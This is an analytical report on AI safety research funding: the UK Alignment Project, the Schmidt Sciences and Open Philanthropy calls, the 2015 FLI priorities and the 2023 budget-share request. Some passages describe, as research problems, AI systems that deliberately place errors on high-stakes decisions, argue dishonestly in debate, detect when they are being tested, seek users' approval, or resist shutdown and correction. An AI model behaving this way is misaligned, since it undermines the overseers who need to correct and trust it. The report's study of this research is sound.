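The Alignment Project funds research on alignment and control. It started with just over £15 million from a coalition that included the British and Canadian institutes, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Successful applicants could get up to £1 million each, and companies could seek venture capital. The project also offered up to £5 million of computing time, according to the launch announcement quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025).

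By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute among the new backers. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

The coalition is international, but it doesn't bring rivals together as the Consensus tries to. The full list of funders in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* includes no Chinese organisation. Singapore is missing too, although its digital minister was still considering how to make the Consensus useful while the project was raising money. Paying into a fund for alignment research would have been one way to do that, but Singapore may have preferred to support researchers at home.

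OpenAI's contribution also shows that a funder can add money without affecting the choice of topics. OpenAI explains in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and paid for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. If the £27 million was spread evenly over the 60 winners, each got £450,000, and OpenAI's share paid for about 12 of them. OpenAI gave the money because independent researchers can explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. It wanted some of this work to be "uncorrelated" with current methods, in case those methods stop working as AI improves. It did not mention the Consensus, and a funder with that aim has little need for a list of what most experts already support.

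### Who wrote the agenda

*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) set out the project's priorities in a series of posts published on 1 August. Benjamin Hilton is head of alignment at the British institute, whose alignment and control teams shaped much of the content with outside collaborators. Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, apparently including Buck Shlegeris, wrote one part, *Research Areas in AI Control* (2025). Shlegeris heads Redwood Research and sits on the project's advisory board.

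UK AISI's alignment team published the main idea behind the project about a day before the Consensus came out, and a day after the institute's research agenda. Its post described a plan to speed up alignment research. The team would start by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe. The sketch would have gaps where nobody could yet support a step. The team would turn these gaps into problems in established fields, then look for experts "who aren't currently working on alignment" and pay them to solve the problems.

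The team's main example was debate between AI systems in front of a weaker judge. One difficulty is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so complicated that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it. Complexity theorists study how much time computations need, so they could work on this problem without first becoming experts in training language models.

Another gap is a problem for learning theorists, who can often prove that a system will succeed in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is 0.001 and the system makes a million decisions, about 1,000 of them will be wrong. Standard theory treats these errors as random, and random errors might do little damage. But an AI system trying to cause harm could make its errors on the decisions that matter most. The team wanted theorists to help rule this out, and thought that existing problems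 alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

The Alignment Project follows this plan on a larger scale. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the questions by discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most practical, and suggests that readers go straight to their own field. The areas include learning theory, probabilistic methods and benchmark design.

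Song and colleagues tried to include in the Consensus what experts agreed was needed, whereas UK AISI concentrated on areas that it thought AI safety researchers "currently" underrated. A list of widely supported topics could still help identify such areas by showing which topics already get attention. But for more ideas, the institute referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Song and colleagues had used documents from the first two as sources, so applicants could have found some of the same topics without seeing the Consensus.

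The two also differ in emphasis. Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, computer scientists who advise the project, praised it for seeking provable guarantees that AI systems are aligned. The Consensus also includes mathematical guarantees of safety, but they are one of the five topics that Bengio and colleagues did not cite in their 2026 note for policymakers.

### What the funders said about their reasons

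UK AISI writes on the project's website that the coalition reflects a "growing global consensus" that alignment is an urgent problem. The institute is describing agreement among governments, companies, academics and philanthropies, and the only evidence it gives is that they support the project. It does not mention the Singapore Consensus or any other document in making this claim.

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called international coordination "necessary" at the launch, according to Greenberg's report for the technology news site DIGIT. He presented the coalition itself as the way to achieve it. When Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced that it was joining, it cited an international document, the International AI Safety Report, but only in passing, to support the claim that current methods probably won't control future systems. It didn't use the Report to explain which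 research it would fund.

The people who ran the project must have known about the Consensus, since British staff had contributed to it and Yoshua Bengio was on the project's advisory board from the start. The Consensus might have made it easier to persuade a government or company to join. But twelve weeks is a short time to recruit about ten funders and agree on terms, so the talks had probably begun before the Consensus came out. Interest in alignment was also growing elsewhere. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the launch.

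The project would therefore probably have gone ahead without the Consensus, with much the same agenda. Evidence against this would have to come from the funders, such as a statement from one of them that it joined because of the meeting in Singapore.

### How the institute chose 60 projects from more than 800

Applicants had six weeks to send a short proposal, including up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. They also had to say which part of the agenda their proposal mostly addressed. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria that every proposal had to meet: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to do the work.

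Researchers from the institute, called research sponsors, judged these first proposals. They then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. To avoid favouritism, a separate panel carried out the final assessment without the sponsors. Each funder could also score the proposals by its own criteria before a selection board made the decisions.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and the coalition funded 60 of those (about 59%), in eight countries. Most of the selection therefore happened when the institute's own researchers read the short proposals. They judged relevance against an agenda the institute had written, and its researchers then helped the shortlisted applicants revise their projects. A few dozen pages of advice from an international committee would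 have had to compete with the institute's influence on which projects were chosen and how they were revised.

UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it was open to original topics outside the agenda's listed areas, and to policy research that served the project's goals. It also encouraged people whom its earlier grant programmes had rejected to apply again. One of these programmes, the Challenge Fund, had opened on 5 March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. Some proposals to the Alignment Project may therefore have been older than the Consensus.

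### Whether the winners were new to AI safety

The winners came from fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Several seem to be the kind of expert the institute had hoped to attract:

- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules, incentives and information shape behaviour. Their project applies this to AI, including the question of when designers should make a system forget what it has learned.
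- Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, also economists, won a grant for work on trust between people and AI systems, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).
- Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto plans to use simulated data from high-energy physics to test how AI systems learn. Because researchers know exactly how the data were made, they can check whether a system has found the true pattern.
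- Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will adapt statistical methods for rare events to estimate failures so unlikely that ordinary testing would never reveal them.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects, including the last two. At Stanford, professors of engineering and statistics won grants for two projects, one on a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system and the other on the data AI agents need to learn what people really want (Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*).

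A researcher's department doesn't show whether the work is new to them, though. Economists and statisticians can study AI for years without changing departments, and these announcements don't describe what the winners would have done without the grant.

Other winners were clearly not newcomers. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, received money for Scientist AI, which was already in the 2025 Consensus. Three researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, will study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. One of them, Sahar Abdelnabi, had already published on the subject. The grant will still increase the amount of research on this question, because it pays for five people to work on it full time for two years, according to the institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

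The project's ideal applicant was an established expert in another field who could apply familiar methods to an alignment problem. The institute welcomed applicants who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, but warned that career changers without relevant experience were less likely to succeed. Doctoral students could lead a project only if their university employed them.

The institute wrote separate questions for economists, statisticians and complexity theorists, which may be a cheaper way to recruit scientists than paying them to retrain. The health research discussed earlier suggests that a call mostly attracts people whose past work resembles it, and the separate questions brought this call closer to the past work of people outside AI safety. But an economist who wins such a grant may carry on with much the same mathematics. The grant has still changed the economist's work if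 they would otherwise have applied that mathematics to auctions, but it has changed little if they were about to study AI anyway.

The 41 shortlisted proposals that did not win offer a way to test whether the money drew new researchers into alignment. These applicants were also interested in alignment and had passed the same first review as the winners. An evaluator could count how many winners and unsuccessful finalists had worked on alignment before July 2025, then compare what the newcomers in each group published over the following years. If the unsuccessful newcomers moved into alignment almost as often as the successful ones, the money made little difference. The comparison would be imperfect because the panel presumably chose the stronger proposals, but it would be much better evidence than a list of the winners' departments.

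### The second round

In February 2026 both the institute and the government announced that a second round would open that summer. It would have been a good test of the revised Consensus, which came out in July, because an evaluator could have compared the project's two agendas to see whether the institute had moved towards the 2026 edition's three priorities.

By August, however, the institute had changed its plans. It told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but money may be part of the explanation. In February the institute had described £27 million as the total available, and it now says it awarded more than that in the first round. If both statements are accurate, the first round used up the fund and another would have needed new contributions.

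The delay matters most for the newcomers. The institute recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months, and the Canadian grants run for one year with a possible second. A statistician who tries alignment for a year and then finds no further funding has good reason to return to their earlier work. The agenda is still online, so what these researchers do next may show how much it influences their work when no funding comes with it.

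### Schmidt Sciences' call for 2026

Schmidt Sciences was also funding AI safety before the Consensus. It announced its AI Safety Science programme in February 2025 and had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects by the end of July. The 2026 call offered larger grants. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to $5 million and sometimes more, over one to three years. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in the larger projects. Proposals were due on 17 May 2026, before the revised Consensus came out, so only the 2025 edition could have influenced them.

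Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out the research agenda for the call, which has three aims:

- **Understanding and predicting misalignment.** An AI system may behave well in training and badly when conditions change. For example, developers may try to train it to be helpful, but it may learn to seek users' approval instead. Schmidt Sciences wants to know why this happens and how to predict it.
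- **Better measurements and remedies.** Researchers should develop tests that predict how a system will behave in real use, and training methods that change what it learns as well as what it says.
- **Overseeing very capable systems.** People need ways to supervise AI systems that outperform them, and to manage the risks when many AI systems interact.

All three overlap with the Consensus. Both documents call for research on scalable oversight, risk measurement and model organisms (deliberately flawed systems). But the overlap could come from shared sources. Schmidt Sciences refers readers to Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety paper for an overview of oversight methods, and Song and colleagues had also used that paper. The topics were also common in the field before either document existed.

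Schmidt Sciences says that experts from universities, industry and nonprofits informed its agenda, but does not name them. One of its staff had contributed to the 2025 Consensus and could have passed on ideas from Singapore. However, the agenda does not cite the Consensus, although it cites dozens of papers and another organisation's research plan. The staff either did not use the Consensus or did not think it important enough to mention.

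### What Schmidt Sciences won't fund

Unlike the Consensus, the agenda also lists nine kinds of work that researchers should not propose. Two are product development and bias research unrelated to the agenda's questions. The table compares the other seven with the Consensus.

| Excluded from the Schmidt Sciences call | Treatment in the Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to authenticate content | Included, as methods for identifying AI-generated content |
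| Model safeguards, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs | Included broadly, under monitoring systems in use and intervening |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities that need security clearance or hazardous materials | Includes testing for dangerous capabilities, and treats some of it as an area of mutual interest |
| Projects only about interpretability | Included, though the 2026 edition questions its practical value |
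| Looking for jailbreaks without studying why models are vulnerable | Included broadly, as research on finding weaknesses in models |
| General capability tests with no clear link to safety | Asks for better measurement of risks, not for general tests |
| Policy and governance | Also excluded |

The Consensus covers each of the first five at least in part. A researcher who works on watermarking could cite it to show that experts consider the subject important, but would still be ineligible for this money.

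Schmidt Sciences may have excluded these subjects because they could be funded in other ways, rather than because it thinks they matter less. It has a separate pilot programme for interpretability. Governments are better suited to running tests that require security clearance. AI companies already have commercial reasons to build filters for their own products, so a philanthropy might expect its money to do more good elsewhere. The 2025 Consensus offers little help in judging who else will pay for the work, because it doesn't assign research to anyone.

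The exclusions show that Schmidt Sciences had to make its hardest choices by some means other than the Consensus. They don't prove that the staff ignored it, because its list is so broad that almost any selection of AI safety topics would fit within it, including one made by someone who had read it closely.

### Whom the Schmidt call was likely to attract

The call was open to researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits anywhere in the world, including, in principle, newcomers to AI safety. According to the agenda, progress will probably require ideas from other fields, such as economics, law and control theory (the engineering study of how to keep machines stable).

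In practice the call seems better suited to people already in the field. Schmidt Sciences organised its questions around problems that AI safety researchers discuss, and an economist would need to learn much of their vocabulary before knowing which question to answer. The British institute had done much of that translation for its applicants. Schmidt Sciences also advertised the call on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Reviewers were to consider each team's expertise, which also favours applicants with a record in the subject.

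For its larger grants, Schmidt Sciences gave priority to projects that were clearly a main focus for the lead researchers. This favours people who already spend most of their time on AI safety, but it could also have changed what newcomers worked on. A newcomer who won such a grant would have had to make a serious commitment, and up to $5 million over three years is enough to redirect much of a research group. The Alignment Project's grants are smaller and shorter, which makes it easier for researchers both to try the field and to leave it.

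Schmidt Sciences planned to tell applicants its funding decisions in summer 2026, so the projects have had little time to produce research. The terms of the call suggest that it will mostly let existing AI safety researchers attempt larger projects.

### Open Philanthropy's earlier call

The field's largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), invited proposals for technical AI safety research in February 2025, before either programme opened. It planned to spend about $40 million and, like the other two funders, published its own list of research areas.

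Applications closed in mid-April, shortly before the meeting in Singapore. The Consensus therefore can't have influenced the list or applicants' topics, although grantmakers could have read it while choosing among the proposals. If the call brought newcomers into the field, it did so without help from the Consensus.

Researchers who won these grants would have begun publishing results in late 2025 and 2026, on many of the topics that the Consensus recommends. If work on those topics grew after May 2025, some of the growth is therefore probably due to a call that closed before the Consensus existed.

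## Two earlier calls: the 2015 research priorities letter and the 2023 request for a third of budgets

Researchers have had only nineteen months to respond to the Singapore Consensus, but any effects of two older documents have had longer to appear. In January 2015 a group of AI scientists published an open letter and a paper listing research topics, and within days Elon Musk pledged $10 million for such research. In October 2023 Chinese and Western scientists asked AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark co-wrote the 2015 paper, signed the 2023 statement and helped plan both editions of the Consensus.

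### What the 2015 paper asked for

The letter came out of a conference in Puerto Rico that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit led by Tegmark, held in early January 2015. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has since collected 11,251 signatures.

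A companion paper set out the topics. In its published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divide them into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term ones include forecasting which jobs AI will automate, deciding who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and working out whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law. They also include four problems in computer science:

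- **Verification** means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its requirements doesn't also do something unwanted.
- **Security** means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control** means letting people correct a system after it starts running.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates a validity problem with a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can repeatedly dump out its dirt and clean it up again, which satisfies the requirement but leaves the floor dirty.

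The long-term priorities apply the same four headings to systems that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and his co-authors suggest research on systems that learn what people value by watching them, on secure "containers" for systems that might misbehave, and on systems that don't resist being switched off. They argue that a modest amount of this research is worthwhile even if systems that capable are unlikely, just as home insurance is worthwhile even if a fire is unlikely.

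Like the Consensus, the paper is a list of research topics, but a looser one. Its topics are examples that "should by no means be construed as an exhaustive list", and it doesn't rank them by importance or give them budgets. It also covers law and economics, which the Consensus mostly leaves out.

### Musk's gift and the grant competition

Musk announced his $10 million on 15 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. He gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, also writes that this widespread agreement led him to fund the programme. No funder or government has credited the Singapore Consensus so directly with a spending decision.

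Musk was not a neutral reader, however. He had attended the conference, signed the letter and advised CSER. He had also endorsed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*. He may well have been considering a gift before he saw the signatures. He cited the scientists' agreement that safety mattered, not any topic in the paper, so a much shorter list of topics might have had the same effect on him.

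FLI used the money to invite proposals, initially planning to award $6 million, and published the priorities paper alongside the call. In March, the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that about 300 teams had applied for a total of roughly $100 million, and that it had invited the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover and added $1.186 million. In July FLI chose 37 teams, about one applicant in eight. It planned to give them about $7 million, but the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists $6.5 million as awarded in the first round. FLI kept the other $4 million of Musk's gift for the areas that proved most promising.

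The winning projects were as varied as the topics in the paper, and included a study of how to keep AI-driven weapons under human control, a project on making AI systems explain their decisions, and a research centre at Oxford and Cambridge. Open Philanthropy welcomed this variety because it thought the field was too young for anyone to know which directions would matter, so it had no use for a ranking.

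Individual reviewers could still make a large difference. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and sat on the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and ten advanced. Open Philanthropy had the impression that those ten would not have advanced without him. Four of them won grants.

### How much of the work was new

Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants after a year and a half. Its staff tried to judge which projects would have happened anyway, so the review is more useful than a count of papers. They thought nine of the 37 projects were promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. They considered four others particularly likely to help the field grow. But eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work regardless, and at least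 some of the six policy and strategy projects might also have gone ahead.

The staff had little confidence in these judgements because they hadn't evaluated the projects in depth. The judgements also weren't independent, since Daniel Dewey, who made many of them, had co-written the priorities paper and helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy. Still, if the review is roughly right, the competition led to research that would not otherwise have existed, though part of the money went to people already committed to the subject.

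Open Philanthropy also became more worried that some applicants would describe their existing work as AI safety and then carry on as before. Even sincere applicants may have been continuing earlier work. One winning team cited FLI's priorities paper and proposed to improve its own models of "corrigible" systems, which don't resist correction. It also promised to "continue our preliminary efforts" on two related problems. The paper already included corrigibility and cited earlier work on it. Russell, who co-wrote the paper, led one of the winning projects. These grants fit the paper's priorities closely, but partly because the paper described what such researchers were already doing.

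Other winners said they were trying something different. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, said his grant would "launch work" on how a system can behave cautiously in situations its designers never imagined. He had signed the letter, so he was sympathetic before he applied, but sympathy alone may not have led him to do the research.

The grantees reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and took part in or organised 87 workshops. Many of the projects were tiny, with an average budget of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) describes a grant of $49,310 for another year of work by a project that forecasts AI progress. That grant and a smaller one from another funder were enough to employ one part-time researcher until September 2016.

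### What became of the topics

The letter also reached the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large American funder of basic research. Open Philanthropy reports that an NSF official contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and that Russell urged the agency to include language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (August 2015) invited research on systems that can assess themselves, predict their own breakdowns and behave as intended after deployment.

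This is good evidence that the 2015 letter affected what a government agency asked for. It is much weaker evidence that the letter affected research, because NSF offered no extra money. The invitation was "neither a special competition nor a new program", and applicants had to compete with everyone else for the existing budget. In 2023, NSF and Open Philanthropy set up a dedicated grant programme for safe AI systems, described in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, but by then NSF had many other reasons to be interested.

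Some of the 2015 topics have lasted. Corrigibility had its own entry in the 2025 Consensus, though not in the main report of the 2026 edition. One of the 37 projects studied how a person could oversee a system in areas too complex to understand unaided, a problem researchers now call scalable oversight. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), another research agenda, noted that many of its proposals could be seen as approaches to the 2015 priorities. But "verification" and "control" are such broad headings that most later safety research would fit under them.

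The competition seems to have done less for research on deep learning, the technology behind today's leading models. Open Philanthropy found the topic somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suspected that FLI's advice to keep proposals below $100,000 had discouraged some strong applicants from leading institutions. Grant size may therefore have affected the choice of topics as much as the paper did.

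### The request for a third

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023, when Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The participants published a statement on 31 October, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park. Its 19 signatories include Tegmark, Dawn Song of Berkeley, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI. None listed a post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

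The signatories asked leading developers to commit to spending at least "one third of their AI R&D" on AI safety, and government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The full text is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Russell heads.

The 2023 request is easier to test than a list of topics because it specifies a number and who should meet it. A company that spends 10% of its research budget on safety has not done what the scientists asked, but there is no similar threshold for judging whether a company that studies six topics from the Consensus has done enough.

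The 2023 request also has gaps. The signatories set no deadline and didn't define safety. The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In English, companies are to spend the money on "AI safety", which could include running safeguards on finished products. In Chinese, a third of research and development funds is to go to AI safety *research*, which is narrower. The request to governments is vaguer, since the signatories didn't specify what total the proportion refers to.

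Two days after the statement, governments at Bletchley reached a "shared ambition" to invest in public testing and other safety research (UK government, 2023). Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took part in the same session, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments were not replying to the scientists, and a shared ambition to invest does not commit them to the third of budgets that the scientists had requested.

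### What companies spend

The most direct recent figure is from Anthropic, where safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what the scientists had asked for, but it covers one company for one week and measures computing power rather than money. Safety research may need more staff and fewer chips than training a new model does, in which case its share of the budget would be higher.

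Employee counts give a similar picture. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compared investment in safety roles to "a rounding error". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the numbers from that column: about 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. The total includes people in sales, law and other jobs outside research, so the share of researchers who work on safety must be higher. But 373 people would be a third of the research staff only if the four companies had about 1,100 researchers between them, or one employee in ten, which seems unlikely for companies whose main business is developing AI.

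The answer also depends on what counts as safety. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all of a company's research computing, monitoring would take up 20 units in every 120, or about 17%. The company would be halfway to a third without funding any new safety research. Monitoring may prevent harm, and it would arguably count under the English wording of the request, but probably not under the Chinese.

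Outsiders can count publications instead. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* describes using a language model to classify companies' research outputs by their titles. Counts from different sources are hard to compare because a list of papers includes more routine work than a company's front page, and neither source shows what the research cost.

Leading developers are probably well short of a third, so they probably haven't complied with the request, but it may still have influenced them. Anthropic's 6% share comes from a single week, so we can't tell whether it has risen from, say, 3% since 2023 or fallen from 10%. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measures. A series of figures would show the trend, though someone would still have to work out what caused it.

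Reaching a third could also mean different things. Suppose a company spends $100 million on AI research, of which $6 million goes to safety. It could move about $27 million to safety from its other research, cutting that research from $94 million to $67 million. Or it could leave its other research alone and add $41 million for safety, for a total of $47 million out of $141 million. Both give a third, but only the first reduces spending on developing more capable AI.

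Economists and campaigners are now working on this question. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that can take extra computing power for safety from either its customers or its capabilities research. In the model, only taking it from research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time. Gan also describes a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project for minimum shares of computing power, including one for safety research. Proposals for a fixed share have therefore continued since the 2023 statement, although companies have not adopted its figure.

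Enforcing a share would require an audit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the purpose of every computing job and disclose the totals. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Their method only separates capabilities research from everything else, so auditors would need to add a separate category for safety.

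### Later statements from the dialogues

The scientists' later requests for research were more like entries in the Consensus. In Venice in September 2024, they asked for ways to let states check developers' safety claims, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for research on AI that is safe by design, as the newsletter *Special Edition* reports. Both requests name worthwhile subjects but give no way to tell when a company or government has done enough.

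Five of the eight people who planned the 2025 Consensus had signed the 2023 request for a third of budgets: Bengio, Russell, Song, Tegmark and Zhang. Yao joined them for the 2026 edition. Yet neither edition asks for a specific amount. One likely reason is that staff of the large AI companies contributed to the Consensus and would have found it hard to endorse a demand on their employers' budgets.

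### Money, precision and addressee

| | 2015 letter and paper | 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million from one signatory within days | None |
| Precision | Example topics in no order | At least a third of AI research and development spending, with no deadline |
| Addressee | AI researchers in general | Leading AI developers and governments |

The 2015 letter was vaguer than the 2023 request but got a better response. A precise request makes it easier to see whether anyone has acted, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to act. In 2015 a rich signatory wanted to fund the research, and researchers could apply for his money without giving anything up. The 2023 signatories asked competing companies to redirect a large part of their budgets, and had no way to reward or punish them.

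The comparison is not entirely fair to the 2023 statement, because AI safety was a tiny field in 2015. Tegmark told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Carrier Management (2015), that all previous investment had gone into making AI more intelligent and that this was the first on the other side. He exaggerated, since a few groups already worked on AI safety, but $7 million was a lot for them. The same amount is about 2% of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. The 43 papers from the first grants equal about 3% of the AI safety papers that *Whose Safety?* counted for 2025. A gift of that size now could help a few good projects, but it would hardly change the direction of the field.

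An endorsement also matters more when a field is small. In 2015 Russell and his co-authors had to defend their agenda against the charge of being "anti-AI", so a letter signed by DeepMind's founders could make the subject more respectable. Ten years later, governments were running AI safety institutes, and most researchers no longer needed eminent scientists to persuade them that the subject was serious.

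## Health research, where the effects of priority lists have been measured

Health researchers have written priority lists for decades. Programmes at the headquarters of the World Health Organization (WHO) named 2,145 research priorities between 2002 and 2017, according to a review summarised in *Ethics and health research priority setting*. Most of these priorities came from consulting experts, as did the Singapore Consensus. But health researchers and funders rarely check what their lists achieve, as Synnot, Tong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluation of the Cochrane Consumers and Communication Group’s systematic review priority-setting project*. Most of the follow-up studies have no comparison group, but they still provide more evidence than AI safety has. Economists have separately measured how scientists respond when a funder offers money for a topic it has chosen.

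### How patients and clinicians agree on a top ten

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit founded in 2004, helps patients, carers and clinicians choose research questions together. It was set up partly because of evidence that researchers were studying things patients cared little about. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) describes a study from 2000 on osteoarthritis of the knee. Drug trials made up the vast majority of published treatment studies, but patients, doctors and physiotherapists had little enthusiasm for them and wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with the disease.

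The Alliance works through "priority setting partnerships", each usually devoted to one condition or type of care. Partnerships organise and pay for themselves, without commercial money, and the Alliance provides guidance, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*. *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* outlines the process:

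1. A steering group forms to run the partnership.
2. A survey asks patients, carers and clinicians what they want research to answer.
3. The group searches the literature to find out which questions already have answers.
4. A second survey asks people to prioritise the questions that remain.
5. The highest-ranked questions go to a final workshop, where participants agree on the top ten.

The result is a ranking, and it says nothing about who should pay for the research.

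### How the CHNRI method scores research

The CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, replaces the workshop with a calculation. More than 200 published studies have used it, according to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*. The WHO used it to set research priorities for five major causes of child deaths, and *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015* describes how it works:

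1. Funders and policymakers define the problem and the criteria for judging research.
2. Technical experts propose research ideas, which the organisers combine into one list.
3. The experts independently score every idea against every criterion.
4. Other stakeholders decide how much weight each criterion should have.
5. The organisers calculate the scores and check how far the experts agreed.

An idea's score on one criterion is the sum of the experts' scores divided by the number of answers received. Its overall score is the weighted mean across criteria:

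priority score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight.

Suppose ten experts compare two ideas for reducing deaths from pneumonia. Option A would test how well community health workers recognise the disease, and option B would develop a new vaccine. Experts score each option on each criterion, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for no. One criterion is whether research could answer the question behind the option. For option B, five experts say yes, two are unsure and three say no, so it scores (5 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.6 on that criterion. The table gives invented scores for the rest.

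| | A: health workers | B: vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Research could answer the question | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Health services could deliver the result | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The result would prevent many deaths | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Priority score with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Priority score if preventing deaths counts double | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Option A wins with equal weights, but option B wins if stakeholders give double weight to preventing deaths, even though no expert has changed their mind. The method lets readers see where such disagreements about values affect the result, but doesn't remove them.

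High scores can also reflect what experts already work on. *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths* warns that its highest-scoring questions may favour research already in progress. Of the people its organisers invited, only about a quarter contributed questions and about one in six completed the scoring.

### What funders thought of the scores

In March 2009 the WHO asked 40 representatives of funding organisations whether they would fund the research priorities that experts had scored highest, and 16 took part (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016, *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*). The participants considered the top ten priorities for each of the five causes of child death. These 50 priorities were roughly the top 5% of the ideas scored. For each cause, the participants divided an imaginary $100 among the ten priorities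 according to how likely their organisations were to fund them.

The average amounts given to the 50 priorities ranged from $2.50 to $20.10. If the priorities had been equally attractive, each would have received $10. Four clearly stood out, including a study of what stops families from using oral rehydration therapy properly. The funders explained that they also cared about things the criteria left out, such as value for money, novelty and fit with their existing investments.

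So funders had strong preferences of their own, even among topics that experts had scored highly. But the exercise measured intentions rather than grants, and the representatives took part anonymously and did not commit their employers to anything.

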